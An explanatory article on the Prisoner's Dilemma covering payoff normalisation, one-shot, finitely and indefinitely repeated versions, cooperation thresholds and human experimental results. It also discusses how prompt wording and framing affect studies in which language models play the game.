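# When behaviour measured in one version of a game carries over to another

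## The Prisoner's Dilemma, its variants and what it means for a result to carry over

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Economists and psychologists use the game to measure how readily people cooperate, and in recent years researchers have had large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play it too. The version of the game affects what a player's choice measures.

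In a single Prisoner's Dilemma with a stranger, cooperating costs the player money and brings nothing back, because nothing can follow from the choice. In the first round of a series with one partner, cooperating may lead the partner to cooperate in round 2, so even a player who cares only about money may have good reason to try it. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó had the same groups of Californian undergraduates play both. Once they had some practice, 9% cooperated in the single game and 46% in the first round of a series that had a three-in-four chance of continuing after each round. Using the 46% to predict how often these students cooperate with a stranger they will not meet again would give an estimate five times too high.

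### The payoffs

The game takes its name from a story that the mathematician Albert Tucker told to an audience of psychologists. In the version retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free. If both confess, both go to prison with the promise of early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence. A prisoner who stays silent cooperates with the accomplice, and one who confesses defects.

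Four letters stand for the payoffs. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects against a cooperator, and S, the "sucker" payoff, to the cooperator on the other side. R is the reward to each for mutual cooperation and P the punishment to each for mutual defection. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S. Many studies use 5, 3, 1 and 0, which gives a player these points:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
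|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defection earns more whatever the partner does, so it dominates cooperation. Mutual defection is also the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Both players then get 1 point each, although mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each.

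Researchers often also require that 2R be greater than T + S, so that two players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than two who always cooperate. The standard numbers meet this requirement, since each player averages 2.5 points a round by taking turns and 3 by always cooperating.

To compare experiments with different payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, subtract P from every payoff and divide by R − P. Mutual defection is then worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, and two numbers describe everything else. The gain from defecting on a cooperator is g = (T − R)/(R − P), and the loss from cooperating with a defector is ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P). For the standard matrix:

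- g = (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1
- ℓ = (1 − 0)/(3 − 1) = 0.5

One unit here is the 2 points that each player gains when the pair moves from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. A player who defects against a cooperator gets one unit more than by cooperating, and a player who cooperates against a defector gets half a unit less than by defecting.

Both numbers are positive in every Prisoner's Dilemma, so in a single play defection dominates whatever their size. Their size matters once the game repeats, and it can differ between games that share the name. A prompt in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) uses prison terms: one year each for mutual cooperation, three each for mutual defection, five for a lone cooperator and none for a lone defector. Counting each year as −1 gives g = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, the reverse of the standard values. Another set of prompts, in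 *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), includes a "harsh" variant that raises only T, to 7. That doubles g and also breaks the rule about taking turns, because alternating now averages 3.5 points a round. If a pair played this variant repeatedly and alternated, a count of "cooperate" choices would rate them as half cooperative, even though they earned more than they would have by always cooperating. The "mild" variant in the same collection (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 0) has payoffs that span fewer points and the standard g of 1, but its ℓ is 2, four times the standard value.

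### Versions that are easy to confuse

Two experiments can share a payoff matrix and still differ in who meets whom and in what the players know about the end.

| Version | Partner | What players know about the end | Can this partner respond later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | One stranger | There is one round | No |
| One-shot with a new partner each round | A different stranger every time | Each meeting lasts one round | No |
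| Finitely repeated | The same throughout | The exact number of rounds | Yes, except after the last round |
| Indefinitely repeated | The same throughout | The chance of another round, δ | Yes, if the game continues |
| Repeated with an unstated end | The same throughout | Nothing definite | Players must guess |

A supergame is one repeated game with one partner, from its first round to its last. Many economists call the indefinitely repeated game "infinitely repeated", since the same theory covers both.

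Researchers have confused repeated games with one-shot games since the first experiments. In January 1950 Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, at the RAND Corporation, had two people play a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times in a row. The pair earned much more than they would have by constantly defecting, which Dresher and Flood took as evidence against the idea that people play equilibrium strategies. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reprints the reply of John Nash, who had defined the equilibrium concept. Nash objected that the hundred rounds were "one large multimove game". A strategy in such a game is a complete plan, including reactions to what the other player has done, so the rounds do not count as a hundred separate tests of the one-shot prediction. He suggested rotating the partners and telling players nothing about the others' choices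 until the end, and he expected quite different results.

Later work supports his claim. Dal Bó cites an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which 55% of choices were cooperative when partners stayed together with a 0.9 chance of continuing, and 6% when players changed partners after every round. But even when partners change, a player's choice can affect how later partners treat her. If Ann defects on Ben, Ben may respond by defecting on Carl, who may then defect on Ann if they meet. Dal Bó prevented this by arranging the pairs so that nobody met twice and no player's choice could influence her future partners.

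A known last round also lowers cooperation. With δ = 3/4, a supergame lasts 1/(1 − δ) = 4 rounds on average, and Dal Bó compared it with a game of exactly four rounds. Cooperation in the first round was 46% in the open-ended version and 35% in the fixed one. In the fixed version it fell to 11% by the last round, close to the one-shot rate. Both versions had the same expected number of rounds, so length alone cannot explain the gap.

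When the experimenter fixes the number of rounds and keeps it secret, players form their own beliefs about when the game will end, which the experimenter neither controls nor observes. *The Shadow of the Past* (Leopold-Wildburger) describes teams who played three such games in a row, each against a new team, without knowing the length or the chance of continuing. They apparently used their earlier games to estimate when the next would stop, and came to treat an open-ended game as a finite one. Two laboratories that both keep the end secret may therefore be running different games.

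Even a full record of choices may not reveal players' strategies or motives. Two players who cooperate in every round may each intend to cooperate whatever happens, or each may be following Grim, a strategy that cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after. Reuben and Suetens (2011) point out in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* that choices in a repeated game also do not show whether a player cooperates only for the sake of later rounds. A drop in cooperation after a switch from fixed to changing partners does not settle this, because it could come from players who no longer have anything to gain by cooperating or from players who would willingly cooperate but now expect others to defect.

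### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text and produces text, so researchers have to describe the game in writing. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt. The prompt tells the model that it is interacting with another agent over several rounds, that both choose between L and R without knowing the other's choice, and how many points each combination earns. It then reports what both did in the previous round and asks for a single character. L counts as cooperation and R as defection.

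The previous round in such a prompt need not have happened. Pal and colleagues asked each model for an opening move and for its response to each of the four possible outcomes of a previous round, repeated each question fifty times, and combined the answers into a strategy. This method shows how a model would respond to events that might seldom arise in actual play. But unlike a student in a laboratory, the model has not played any earlier rounds, so it has only the prompt to go on and must fill in whatever the prompt omits. The phrase "several rounds" leaves the end of the game unspecified, and the researchers replaced the phrase with an explicit stopping probability only in a later experiment.

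Researchers can also misread the reply. *Impact of Task Phrasing* includes a flipped version of its prompt in which, if one prisoner "defects" and the other "cooperates", the first serves five years and the second goes free. A researcher who counted "cooperate" replies to that prompt as cooperation would be recording defections.

### Changing the game and changing its presentation

Rotating the partners, announcing the last round or raising T changes the game itself. Framing changes the wording, names, units or layout, but not the rules or payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a story with the same structure as the prisoners' dilemma. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each may keep their cap or give it to the other. Both would rather have two caps than one. Keeping is the dominant choice, but both would be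 better off if they swapped. Few people would feel the same about this situation as about the prisoners', even though the structure is the same.

A player who understood the rules perfectly and cared only about points would ignore how a Prisoner's Dilemma is worded. Actual players respond to the wording for several reasons, including their beliefs about their partners. Ockenfels and Schier (2019), in *Games as frames*, note that people's willingness to cooperate changes when the same game is presented as a cooperation game or as a competition game, and that the wording may affect what players expect of each other. Those expectations matter to someone who will cooperate as long as the partner does, but not to someone who wants only points, since defection earns more whatever the partner does.

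Norms can have a similar effect. Roth describes an experiment of the early 1950s in which players in symmetric positions agreed on equal shares so often that the experimenters recommended using asymmetric games in future. In Roth's reading, they suspected that concern for fairness can outweigh the money on offer when a situation seems to call for it. The players are then in a different game from the one the experimenter designed, because they care about more than the money.

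Some players misread the rules. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024), in *Homo-Silicus*, gave three models of that time a version in which each player could keep a sum of money or send double the amount to the other. This description implies a full set of Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs (g and ℓ are both 1), but in early trials the models did not work them out correctly, so the researchers added the matrix to the prompt. They remark that studies with people also rarely check whether participants have worked out the payoffs. The order of the games affected cooperation too. Each prompt contained three games with different stakes, and the models cooperated most in whichever came first, whether its stakes were low or high.

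The names of the options can affect a language model's choices more than the payoffs do. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the larger of its four models cooperated at or near 100% whenever the options were named Cooperate and Defect, even after the researchers rescaled the payoffs. When the options were renamed Circle and Square, play became noisy and mixed in all four models. A cooperation rate measured with the first pair of names is therefore poor evidence about behaviour with the second, although the game is formally the same.

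It is not always clear whether a change affects the game itself or only its presentation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit numerical payoffs to realistic stories and found that models moved towards self-interested play. The formal game was the same, but with the numbers, models no longer had to guess how much was at stake, so part of the effect may be a response to new information.

### Four things that may carry over

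Whether a finding "carries over" to another version depends on the kind of finding. A level is how often something happens in one condition, such as 46% cooperation in round 1. An effect is the difference between two conditions, and its direction may carry over to a new version even if its size does not. A ranking orders players from most to least cooperative.

An old result on repetition shows how these can differ. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan varied the chance of another round and recorded first-round cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from later experiments and estimated what those experiments would have found with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs, both in the players' first supergame (a full series of rounds with one partner) and after more practice.

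| First-round cooperation | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.895 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan, observed | 19% | 36% | 17 points |
| Later experiments, 1st supergame | 49% | 62% | 14 points |
| Later experiments, 7th supergame | 30% | 69% | 39 points |
| Later experiments, 15th supergame | 20% | 81% | 61 points |

The levels for beginners differ widely. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest this is because the 1978 participants played against a programmed opponent and competed for a prize instead of earning money in proportion to their points. The effect has the same direction in every row. Its size carries over fairly well from one set of beginners to another, but not at all to experienced players, for whom it is more than three times as large.

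In *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) explain why the direction of an effect carries over under weaker conditions than its size. Cooperation depends on many causes. A change in one of them will have the same size of effect elsewhere only if its influence doesn't depend on the level of the others and is equally strong over its whole range. The direction will hold if the influence always runs one way and nothing in the new setting reverses it. Even the direction can fail to hold. In Murnighan and Roth's larger 1983 study, first-round cooperation rose from 18% to 37% as δ went from 0.105 to 0.5, then fell to 29% at 0.895.

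Cooperation rates near the limit can also hide an effect. Four of the five models that Pal and colleagues tested cooperated in all fifty of their opening moves. A change that makes people more cooperative could not raise that figure, so the lack of an increase would not show whether the models respond to the change. Any single rate is hard to interpret because, according to *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), it may reflect a stable property of the model, the particular payoff scale and framing, or a different rule of play.

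Players' rankings can change between two games even when the averages stay the same, since the same share of players may cooperate in both without being the same people. Reuben and Suetens cite a study by Anna Dreber and others that found no correlation between people's strategies in an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and their behaviour in a dictator game, where one person divides a sum and the other has no say.

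## Repetition with an uncertain end

In an indefinitely repeated game, a player who defects today risks losing the partner's cooperation in every round that follows. Whether that risk outweighs the immediate gain depends on the payoffs and on δ, the chance of another round.

### When cooperation can pay

Suppose that Ann wants only to earn as many points as possible, and that her partner Ben plays Grim. He cooperates until she defects, then defects for good. If Ann always cooperates, she gets R in every round. Round 2 takes place with probability δ, round 3 with probability δ², and so on, so her expected total is

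R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

If she defects in round 1, she gets T once. Ben then defects in every later round, and the best she can do is defect as well, which earns her P each time:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = g/(1 + g)

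For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At that value the game lasts two rounds on average, and Ann expects 6 points whether she cooperates (3 + 3) or defects (5 + 1).

Ann gains nothing by waiting and defecting later. The chance of another round is always δ, so if both have cooperated up to round 10, she faces the same choice then as in round 1. Ben's threat is also credible, because once he expects Ann to defect for good, his best reply is to defect too. Two Grim players are therefore in equilibrium whenever δ is at or above the threshold. Below the threshold, no other strategy can sustain mutual cooperation either, because none punishes a defection more harshly.

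The threshold differs between games with the same name. It is one third for the prison-term prompt described earlier (g = 0.5) and two thirds for the "harsh" variant with T = 7 (g = 2). With δ = 0.6, self-interested players could sustain mutual cooperation in the first game but not in the second.

The calculation assumes that players value every point equally and believe the δ they are told. Dal Bó and Fréchette doubt that participants take the stated probability quite literally, since a server may crash and nobody expects to stay in a laboratory forever. They therefore trust comparisons between treatments more than conclusions that depend on the exact value of δ.

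Even when δ is high enough, the players may not cooperate. If Ben always defects, Ann's best reply is to always defect too, so mutual defection is an equilibrium at every δ. Many other equilibria lie between constant defection and constant cooperation. The economist Jean Tirole called their number "an embarrassment of riches". Theorists have often assumed that players will reach the equilibrium that is best for all of them, for instance when firms collude on prices, but a δ above the threshold is no reason to expect this. The threshold also doesn't depend on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, because it is calculated as if Ann were certain that Ben will start by cooperating.

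### How confident a player has to be

Now suppose that Ann is unsure about Ben. She believes that he plays Grim with probability p and otherwise defects in every round, and she is choosing between the same two strategies. With payoffs rescaled so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, her expected totals are:

| | Ben plays Grim | Ben always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays Grim | 1/(1 − δ) | −ℓ |
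| Ann always defects | 1 + g | 0 |

Playing Grim against a defector costs Ann ℓ in round 1 and nothing afterwards, because she then defects too. On average Grim earns her p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ, and always defecting earns her p(1 + g). The two are equal when

p × [1/(1 − δ) − (1 + g) + ℓ] = ℓ

Solving for p gives the smallest belief in Ben at which Grim is worth trying:

p* = (1 − δ)ℓ / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)]

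Ann earns more from Grim if her p is above p*, and more from always defecting if it is below. When δ is below g/(1 + g), no belief is high enough for Grim to earn her more, and researchers set p* to 1.

The same calculation in points, for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, shows why p* falls as δ rises:

| δ | Average rounds | Gain from Grim if Ben plays Grim | Loss from Grim if Ben always defects | p* |
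|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 − 6 = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 − 6.5 = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 12 − 8 = 4 | 1 | 0.2 |

Each p* is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. The loss is always the one point that Ann gives up in round 1, while the gain grows with the length of the game. At δ = 0.5, cooperation is just possible in equilibrium, but Ann would have to be certain that Ben plays Grim. At δ = 0.75, a one-in-five chance that he does is enough.

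If p* is below 0.5, Grim is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to play either strategy. Economists then call cooperation "risk dominant". This requires δ to be at least (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ), which is 0.6 for these payoffs.

Unlike the equilibrium threshold, p* depends on ℓ. The "mild" variant from the previous section has the same threshold as the standard game, 0.5, but its larger ℓ gives it a p* of 0.5 at δ = 0.75, compared with 0.2 in the standard game. A researcher who checked only whether cooperation was an equilibrium would treat the two games as equivalent.

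Real players have far more than two strategies, so p* is a simplification, but it is less restrictive than it looks. Replacing Grim with tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last choice, leaves p* unchanged because tit-for-tat earns the same as Grim against itself, against Grim and against constant defection. Dal Bó and Fréchette also review attempts to identify the strategies people use, either by asking players for them or by inferring them from choices. Constant defection, Grim and tit-for-tat together made up most of the strategies identified in 15 of the 17 treatments they list.

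### What people do

Experiments support the main prediction that a higher δ brings more cooperation. In Dal Bó's experiment in California, students who had already played three games of a given type cooperated in 9% of choices in one-shot games, 27% with δ = 1/2 and 38% with δ = 3/4.

He also tested the equilibrium threshold by using two payoff matrices, both with T = 100 and S = 10. The first has R = 65 and P = 35, and the second has R = 75 and P = 45. The threshold is 0.54 for the first matrix and 0.45 for the second, so with δ = 1/2 mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of the rounds with the first matrix and in 19% with the second. In one-shot games, by contrast, mutual cooperation was rare with either matrix and slightly rarer with the second.

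A single experiment cannot show how far such results depend on its payoffs, instructions or participants. For their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore pooled the raw data from 15 papers. The data cover 32 combinations of δ, g and ℓ and include 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants. Every participant knew δ, kept the same partner throughout a supergame and saw what that partner had done. Nearly three-quarters of the participants came from studies co-written by Dal Bó, Fréchette or both, but the main results also hold without those studies.

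The table gives the share who cooperated in the first round, and sorts the same treatments in two ways.

| Type of game | 1st supergame | 7th supergame | 15th supergame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| p* is above 0.5 | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| p* is 0.5 or lower | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Among experienced players, about half cooperate when cooperation is an equilibrium, but the rate varies widely between games. With δ = 0.875 and g = ℓ = 1/3, 86% cooperated at the start of the seventh supergame. With δ = 0.75, g = 1 and ℓ = 8, hardly anyone did. Cooperation is an equilibrium in both, but p* is 0.05 in the first and 0.8 in the second.

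Cooperation also depends on how far p* is below 0.5. When p* is above 0.5, experienced players cooperate about as rarely as in one-shot games, and as it falls below 0.5, they cooperate more. With δ = 0.875, g = 0.5 and ℓ = 3.5, p* is 0.35, yet only about a third cooperated. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues fitted a curve to these data from supergames 16 to 20. It implies first-round cooperation of about 24% at p* = 0.69, 50% at 0.33 and 85% at 0.04.

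An earlier experiment shows the same pattern within one laboratory. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), 266 New York students each played between 23 and 77 supergames. T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 stayed fixed, and only R and δ varied between groups. The survey reproduces later estimates of the share of students who had settled on constant defection by the later part of the sessions. The values of p* follow from the payoffs.

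| R | δ | p* | Share who always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 1 | 91% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 66% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 76% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 49% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0% |

Constant defection becomes rarer as p* falls, apart from one reversal between neighbouring values. Results in the lower rows still vary a good deal. Cooperation rose with experience across the three groups with p* below 0.5 combined, but in several individual sessions it fell and ended far from universal.

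An alternative index to p* is the amount by which δ exceeds the risk-dominance threshold. The two are so strongly correlated in the pooled treatments (−0.92) that Dal Bó and Fréchette could not tell which predicts better. They prefer p* on theoretical grounds.

### Experience changes the effect of repetition

How much a higher δ raises cooperation depends on how many supergames the participants have played. With Roth and Murnighan's payoffs (g = ℓ = 0.5), as the previous section showed, the estimated gap in first-round cooperation between δ = 0.105 and δ = 0.895 widens from 14 percentage points in the first supergame to 61 in the fifteenth. p* is 1 at the lower δ and 0.06 at the higher one, so beginners cooperate at fairly similar rates in two games with opposite incentives. At δ = 0.5, where p* is 0.5, practice makes little difference. The fitted rate is 55% in the first supergame and 50%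 in the fifteenth. The statistical model used for these estimates contains only g, ℓ and δ, so it did not force them to agree with p*.

Fewer than half of the participants played at least fifteen supergames, so the last estimates come from a narrower set of experiments. But every treatment included at least seven, and the gap had already widened considerably by the seventh.

In the New York experiment, data from the first supergame alone would have wrongly suggested that repetition made no difference. With R = 40, beginners cooperated no more at δ = 0.75 than at δ = 0.5, but by the later part of the sessions, 11% always defected at δ = 0.75, compared with 76% at δ = 0.5.

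Participants in Roth and Murnighan's two studies played only one supergame per condition, and in 1995 Roth called the results equivocal. Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal compared single and repeated play in a game about contributing to a shared project, where players did not know each other's costs. Contributions rose only from 29% in single play to 40% in repeated play with a 0.9 chance of continuing. Inexperience may not fully explain the small rise, because this game was more complicated than the Prisoner's Dilemma. But Dal Bó and Fréchette find the same small effect of repetition in the first supergames of newer Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, which suggests that practice is the main reason the early and later results differ.

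Participants seem to learn mainly about each other. If a player's last partner opened by cooperating, the player is 12 percentage points more likely to open the next supergame by cooperating, even though the new partner is usually someone else. We would expect this if players were estimating how many others in the room cooperate.

Players also cooperate more after longer games. A player whose previous supergame lasted fifteen rounds is about 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate than one whose previous supergame lasted five. Misunderstanding of δ probably explains little of this difference. When Dal Bó asked participants how long such games last on average, they guessed 1.96 rounds for δ = 1/2 and 3.81 for δ = 3/4, close to the true values of 2 and 4. More likely, players learn from a long game how much they can gain by cooperating.

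Chance can therefore lead two groups to behave differently even under identical rules. If most people's belief that their partners will cooperate is close to p*, a few early defectors or a run of short games may lead one group to defect while another learns to cooperate. Two laboratories can therefore get different results even when their participants are similar.

Some groups also learn more than others. In an experiment by Eugenio Proto and colleagues, which Dal Bó and Fréchette review, participants with higher and lower scores on an intelligence test played in separate groups. When δ was high, both groups behaved alike in the first supergame, but the higher-scoring group then learned to cooperate more than the other. When δ was lower, this difference did not appear.

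### From pairs to larger groups

The relationship between p* and cooperation comes from two-player games. Boczoń and colleagues used it to predict behaviour in groups of four and ten, so their study directly tests whether a finding carries over to another version of the game.

In their game, cooperation succeeds only if everyone in the group cooperates. When all the others cooperate, a player gets $20 for cooperating and either $29 or $21 for defecting, depending on the treatment. When at least one other player defects, a defector gets $11 and a cooperator gets $2 or $10, respectively. Cooperating therefore always costs $9 in one treatment and $1 in the other. With δ = 3/4, a player can expect three more rounds after the first, each worth $9 more under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection. A player who cooperates in round 1 thus gives up $9 or $1 for a chance of gaining $27 later.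 Grim is worth trying if the chance that all the others play it is at least 9/27 (one third) in the $9 treatment, or 1/27 in the $1 treatment.

If a player in a group of four thinks each of the other three plays Grim with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that all three do is p³. In the expensive version p³ must reach one third, so the threshold p* is 0.69. For a pair it would be 0.33. In the cheap version p* is 0.33 for a group of four and 0.69 for a group of ten. The researchers chose these numbers so that the effects of a larger group and a lower cost would cancel out. If behaviour depends only on p*, a pair that pays $9 to cooperate should behave like a group of four that pays $1.

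A rival hypothesis was that players expect all the others to act alike. Group size would then make no difference.

Undergraduates in Pittsburgh played twenty supergames each. The table compares their choices in the last five with predictions from the two-player data.

| Group size and cost of cooperating | p* | Round 1: predicted | Round 1: observed | Later rounds: predicted | Later rounds: observed |
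|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, $9 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% | 37% | 45% |
| 4 players, $1 | 0.33 | 50% | 79% | 37% | 41% |
| 4 players, $9 | 0.69 | 24% | 4% | 16% | 1% |
| 10 players, $1 | 0.69 | 24% | 36% | 16% | 18% |

At a cost of $9, increasing the group size from two players to four almost eliminated cooperation. This rules out the hypothesis that players expect everyone else to act alike. The predictions for the later rounds are close in three of the four treatments and in the right direction in the fourth.

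Although p* carried over as a guide to whether groups would keep cooperating, it did not carry over as a guide to how many people would cooperate in the first round. The two treatments with a p* of 0.33 should have the same first-round cooperation rate, but their rates differ by 29 percentage points, and the rates in the two with a p* of 0.69 differ by 32. In both comparisons, people cooperated more when it cost $1, even though the group was larger. Boczoń and colleagues estimate that more players cooperated unconditionally when it was cheap, perhaps out of concern for others, and p* does not account for such players.

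Two further changes gave results broadly in line with p*. In some sessions the group size switched halfway from four to two, or from two to four. With practice, players moved towards the cooperation rates found in groups that had been the new size from the start. In another version only two of the four players had to cooperate, but the players had to guess which two, and p* correctly predicted less cooperation. The researchers found a similar pattern in the long-run behaviour of learning algorithms of the type companies use to set prices.

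The relationship between p* and cooperation did not hold when players could talk beforehand. In a treatment where fewer than 1% of choices after round 1 were cooperative, free-form messages before play raised cooperation to 95% in round 1 and 80% afterwards. The payoffs and δ were unchanged, so p* was too. p* measures how much confidence a player needs in order to cooperate, and a conversation can supply that confidence. When δ was lowered until cooperation was at best barely an equilibrium, talking no longer helped. An estimate based on p* therefore applies only to players who have no other way to find out what their partners intend.

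### A new partner every round

The value of δ also means little without knowing whom the next round will be with. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, kept the payoffs (g = ℓ = 1) and a 0.9 chance of another round the same in two treatments. In one, players stayed with the same partner for the whole supergame. In the other, the computer drew a new anonymous partner from the group of 14 before every round. The earlier section gave the overall results, and the changes over a session show how they came about:

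| Cooperation | Same partner | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Very first choice | 48% | 43% |
| First half of the session | 46% | 11% |
| Second half of the session | 63% | 5% |

The first choices did not differ significantly, although everyone had heard the matching rule. Here too, the incentives had a visible effect on behaviour only after people had played.

In theory, cooperation could have survived even among strangers. The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that a group can sustain it by contagion. Anyone who meets a defector defects from then on, so a single defection spreads until it reaches the person who started it. Duffy and Ochs checked that, with their payoffs, this threat would support full cooperation in any group of up to 30. In practice, the threat failed even in groups of six, where a defection would have reached the person who started it much sooner. Telling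 players what their new partner had done in the previous round helped little, and cooperation still averaged less than 20%.

Habits formed under one matching rule did not carry over when the rule changed in the middle of a session. Groups that had learned to cooperate with fixed partners stopped almost at once when they began to change partners every round. Groups that had learned to defect among strangers started to cooperate when they got fixed partners, possibly even faster than beginners did.

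Duffy and Ochs also examined whether people's answers about a one-shot game predicted their later choices. Before three of the sessions with changing partners, they asked each participant how many of the other 13 people would have to cooperate in a single game before they would too. Between a fifth and a half said they would never cooperate. Among the rest, the conditional cooperators, the typical answer was 8. The researchers combined these answers with each player's forecasts of the others' behaviour, and the result matched later choices 84% of the time for the conditional cooperators and 99% for those who had ruled out cooperation. But only about 4% of all later choices were cooperative, so always predicting defection would have been right about 96% of the time. The better evidence is that conditional cooperators cooperated more, typically three to five times as often as the others. Many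 of them would apparently have cooperated if they had expected enough others to.

Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari, however, found steady and fairly high cooperation in anonymous groups of four with changing partners, with δ = 0.95 and g = ℓ = 1/3. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that with payoffs so favourable to cooperation, one would expect a good deal of it even in one-shot games. About a third of the strategies in that experiment were unconditional cooperation, which does not punish defectors, so much of the cooperation may not have depended on the threat of contagion.

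## Known last rounds and the motives behind cooperation

In an open-ended game, the threat of later punishment supports cooperation. When both players know which round is the last, that threat fails in that round because nobody can punish a defection after the game ends. A player who cares only about points therefore defects in the last round, which also affects earlier rounds.

### Reasoning back from the end

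Suppose Ann and Ben play exactly ten rounds with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each cares only about their own points. Round 10 is in effect a one-shot game, so both defect. In round 9, each can foresee that the other will defect in round 10 whatever happens now, so cooperating cannot earn a later reward and both defect again. The same argument applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction. Ann and Ben end up with 10 points each, when constant cooperation would have given them 30 each.

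The argument needs stronger assumptions for earlier rounds. To defect in round 10, Ann only has to notice that the game is ending and that defection pays more. To defect in round 9, she must also expect Ben to defect in round 10. To defect in round 8, she must expect Ben to defect in round 9 because he predicts that she will defect in round 10. Defecting in round 1 requires a chain of nine such beliefs.

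This standard also applies only to players who know when the game ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version that applied it to language models even though the prompts did not include the 15-round limit.

### A small chance that the partner reciprocates

Contrary to the prediction of constant defection, players in experiments often cooperated for a while and earned more than they would have by always defecting. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that selfish and fully rational players might do the same if they are not quite certain that their partner is selfish too.

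A small doubt about whether the other player will always defect can be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose Ann thinks that Ben plays tit-for-tat with probability q and always defects with probability 1 − q. She compares defecting in all ten rounds with cooperating for as long as Ben does and then defecting in round 10.

| | Ben plays tit-for-tat | Ben always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates until round 9, then defects | 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 | 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 |
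| Ann always defects | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 | 10 × 1 = 10 |

The patient plan gains her 18 points if Ben reciprocates and loses her 1 if he does not. If q is the probability that he reciprocates, the plan is the better choice when 18q is more than 1 − q, so q only has to exceed 1/19, or about 5%. For a game of N rounds the threshold is 1/(2N − 1), which is about 14% for four rounds and 33% for two.

In this calculation a selfish Ben simply defects. Kreps and colleagues let him think ahead as well. In their model Ben is either a tit-for-tat player or a selfish player who can pretend to be one, and Ann does not know which. Their proof runs roughly as follows:

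- If both know that Ben is selfish, backward induction applies and they defect until the end.
- A selfish Ben who defects straight after Ann has cooperated gives himself away, because a tit-for-tat player would never do that. He gets T once and mutual defection from then on.
- Ann can protect herself by cooperating until Ben first defects. With n rounds to go, and mutual defection worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, this earns her at least qn − ℓ on average. The more rounds remain, the more she stands to gain.
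- Ben can share in those gains by imitating tit-for-tat. If enough rounds remain, they are worth more to him than a single T.

The proof guarantees that a selfish Ben imitates tit-for-tat as long as more than (2(1 + g) + 4ℓ + 2q)/q rounds remain. For the standard payoffs this is 6/q + 2, or 62 rounds if q is 10%. Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose, and cooperation may last until much closer to the end. This threshold does not depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 1,000 rounds, a 10% chance that Ben is a tit-for-tat player is enough to keep a selfish Ben reciprocating for more than 900.

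Ben has a reason to keep pretending he isn't selfish even if Ann knows he is, as long as he is unsure whether she knows. Ann has a reason to play along because she profits from the pretence too.

The type of doubt matters, however. In a second model, a player may suspect that the partner enjoys mutual cooperation too much to want to exploit a cooperator. Cooperation until near the end is then possible only if both players suspect this of each other, and even then it is one of several equilibria.

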